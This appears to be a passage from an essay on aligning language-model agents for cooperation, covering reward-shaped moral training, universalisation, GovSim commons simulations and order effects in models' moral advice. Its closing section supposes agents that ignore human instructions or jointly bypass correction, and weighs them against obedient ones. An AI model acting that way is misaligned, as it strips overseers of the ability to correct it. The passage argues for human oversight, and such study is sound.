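A developer who knows which behaviour is right could reward it without waiting for it to evolve. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. The model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, with the usual payoffs except that a lone defector got 4 points instead of 5. The researchers called the moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model couldn't rely on descriptions of the game in its training data.

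| Reward | What counted | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points | To defect |
| Norm | A penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated | To cooperate in general, and almost always with a cooperator |
| Welfare | Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| Selfish plus norm | Its own points, minus the same penalty | To cooperate about half the time, while avoiding defection against a cooperator |

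The payoffs for a single round explain most of these results. Defecting earns the model 1 extra point whatever its partner does. The norm's penalty of 3 points outweighs this after the partner has cooperated, but doesn't apply after the partner has defected, so the combined reward favours tit-for-tat. Under the welfare reward, cooperating always adds 2 points to the total. The selfish model would have earned more for itself against tit-for-tat by cooperating. It seems to have learned from each round's points without connecting its move to the partner's next one.

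In another test, the researchers trained models with a selfish reward for 500 rounds of updates, then with a moral reward for 500 more. These models became more cooperative after the switch, though during training they didn't catch up with models that had received only moral rewards. In later tests, the two groups played similarly.

Tennant and colleagues also tried the trained models on four new games, with new names for the moves and a partner that played at random. The norm carried over well. The model trained on it almost never defected against a partner who had just cooperated, even though a random partner couldn't retaliate. This is close to the test of keeping faith with a powerless partner, but the model's input covered only the previous round, which couldn't show that the partner was powerless, so the model was probably following a habit.

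The welfare-trained model cooperated almost regardless of the game, including in one where the players had to defect to get the highest total payoff. It had learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating raised welfare, and kept doing so where it lowered welfare. The models also relied on the names of the moves, and their behaviour changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2".

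Supporters of this route can point out that anyone can read and debate the reward, whereas values learned from thousands of human ratings are hard to inspect. But these rewards can leave out people the players affect, such as a cartel's customers. The norm would penalise a seller for breaking a cartel's price agreement, because that is defecting against partners who cooperated. The welfare reward adds up the players' points, so it would favour a cartel if the customers weren't players. Including the customers requires information about their gains and losses, just as Advantage Alignment needs the partner's rewards during training.

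Researchers have also trained models on written dilemmas. *MoralReason* (2025) rewarded a model for reasoning in line with a chosen moral theory. Training towards duty-based ethics raised the model's score for agreement with that theory by 0.45, to 0.657, on unfamiliar dilemmas. Training towards utilitarianism also worked, but training towards virtue ethics was less successful. Developers can therefore steer a model's moral reasoning, though this is useful only if they steer it well. Good answers to written dilemmas also may not carry over to action. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), language models playing repeated social dilemmas often failed to act morally when doing so lowered their payoff, even though the game's story made the moral choice explicit.

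### What if everybody did that?

Moral rules often forbid acts that would be harmless if only one person did them. In 2020, the psychologist Sydney Levine and her colleagues proposed that people judge such acts partly by universalisation, asking what would happen if everybody who wanted to do the same thing did it. Suppose a lake's fish can survive five people using a powerful new hook. Using one seems fine if only three people want to, but wrong if twenty do, even if the other nineteen never buy one. Adults in the study followed this pattern, and children made similar judgements.

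Economists have a formula for an agent that reasons partly in this way, which they call *homo moralis*. It gives a weight of 1 − κ to what it will actually get and κ to what it would get if its partner made the same choice. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a partner who cooperates with probability *p*, it cooperates when

κ > (1 + *p*)/(3 + *p*)

The threshold is one third if the partner is sure to defect and one half if the partner is sure to cooperate, so above one half the agent cooperates with anyone. Unlike the argument for cooperating with a copy, this doesn't require the agent to believe that its partner will make the same choice. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) worked out what such an agent and a purely selfish one would do in a version of the game where the players move in turn, then used these choices as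 examples to train GPT-4o to play each role.

The best-known test of universalisation with language models used GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource such as a fishery. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) found that most models exhausted the resource, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did much better when they could talk to one another. They also did better with an extra sentence in their instructions, which *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes as telling them that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain amount.

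Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever is left after each month's fishing doubles, up to 100 tonnes. Five fishers can take 10 tonnes each every month forever. If they take 15 each, 25 tonnes are left and the lake recovers only to 50. If they try to take 15 each again, they empty the lake. An agent that can't work this out may destroy the fishery without wanting to cheat anyone.

The sentence includes arithmetic that the agents would otherwise have to do themselves, as well as a prompt to think about everybody. The improvement may therefore come more from better information than from moral reasoning. Researchers could test this by telling some agents only that the stock will shrink if the total catch exceeds 50 tonnes. If those agents did equally well, the appeal to "everyone" would have added little.

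Later research has looked more at institutions, including elected leaders, sanctions and reputation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses GovSim to study whether agents can govern themselves by changing their own rules. Agents have to do more in these studies than when they are given a sentence that contains the answer.

Universalisation also leaves some choices open. In the button poll, everybody pressing red works as well as everybody pressing blue, so asking what would happen if everybody did the same doesn't settle which to press, or what to do about people who will press the other button. The answer also depends on who counts as everybody. If only sellers count, a cartel member who asks what would happen if every seller kept the price high will conclude that everybody gains, even though buyers pay more.

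### Working out what people would agree to

Scanlon's contractualism gives everyone affected a say, including the cartel's customers, but an agent can't negotiate with everyone before every decision. In 2025, Levine, Franklin and colleagues proposed resource-rational contractualism, in which an AI system approximates the agreement people would reach and puts in more effort when more is at stake. It might follow a familiar rule in an ordinary case, use universalisation in an unfamiliar one, and simulate a negotiation or consult people when a mistake would be serious.

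Suppose that in 90% of cases a familiar rule matches what people would agree to. A simulated negotiation matches it in 98% of cases, but running one is as bad as 1 unit of harm. The simulation prevents 8 mistakes in every 100 decisions, so it is worth running if each mistake does more than 12.5 units of harm. But the agent has to estimate that harm before it has thought the case through, so it may miss the cases where a familiar rule leads to disaster.

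In a simulated negotiation, the agent also has to speak for every side and weigh their claims consistently. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of consistency in 48,000 simulated conversations, using 200 dilemmas and four models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and two versions of Gemini. A simulated user asked whether to do something and gave one reason for it and one against. Swapping the order of the reasons reversed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model.

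The models tended to give more weight to the second reason, but on average this effect was significant only when the two reasons came in separate messages. Remarks about the weather made no difference. When the user stated an opinion at the start, the Gemini and GPT models moved towards it by 2% to 6.5% on average, while Claude showed no significant shift. But in dilemmas about what an AI agent should do, Claude also barely responded to good new reasons for acting.

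Some of the reversals may be less serious than they seem. A user who raises an objection later may be showing what worries them most. The dilemmas had no obvious answer, so a small shift could reverse a recommendation. Tennant and colleagues also ran each version only once, so it is hard to tell how often the same conversation would have ended differently by chance. People's moral judgements also change with order, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) says it is still unclear whether models are worse. But even a human level of inconsistency would be a problem for agents that need to predict one another. Two agents running on the same model could hear the same claims in a different order and reach opposite conclusions about what is fair, so neither would be legible in Agarwal's sense.

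Levine and Michael Muthukrishna, who studies how cultures evolve, lead a programme that will test agents' reasoning about rules and agreements. The Centre for Human Progress's *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) describes plans to put populations of agents in more lifelike simulations to find out which mechanisms from human societies help them cooperate. The programme starts from the concern that agents that each serve their own user faithfully can still produce results no user wanted.

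Unlike Softmax, the programme plans to judge the agents' norms against explicit standards of fairness, because punishment can sustain a harmful custom as easily as a useful one. Punishment also burdens whoever carries it out, so in a human group each member would rather leave it to someone else. Developers can decide which agents take on that burden, an option human societies rarely have.

### Keeping human authority as well

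None of these methods lets developers be sure that an agent has good values, which is the main reason to keep people able to correct it. Suppose people's instructions are wrong one time in ten, and following a wrong instruction does 1 unit of damage. An obedient agent then does 0.1 units of damage per decision on average. An agent free to ignore its instructions avoids this damage if its goals are good, but does 5 units per decision if they are bad. Letting the agent ignore instructions is better only if the chance of bad goals is below 2%. If a more powerful agent could do 50 units of damage per decision, the chance would have to be below 0.2%.

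Softmax could reply that a powerful agent with bad goals wouldn't obey. That is a good reason to care about what agents value and not to depend on control alone. But people can still use control to catch mistakes in agents that accept it, and they don't have to give it up to train agents in groups. Agarwal's own safeguards, such as audits and institutions, already give some people authority over what agents do.

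An agent could refuse to help with something it considers wrong and still accept human authority by letting people switch it off or retrain it. It would then be less useful to anyone who wanted to misuse it, and people could stop it if its judgement was wrong. They would also need to oversee groups of agents, because agents that accept correction individually may bypass it when they act together.

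This arrangement is weakest when the person in charge is the problem, because someone who can retrain an agent can also train it to stop refusing. Requiring several independent people to approve retraining would make that harder, but would also slow urgent corrections.
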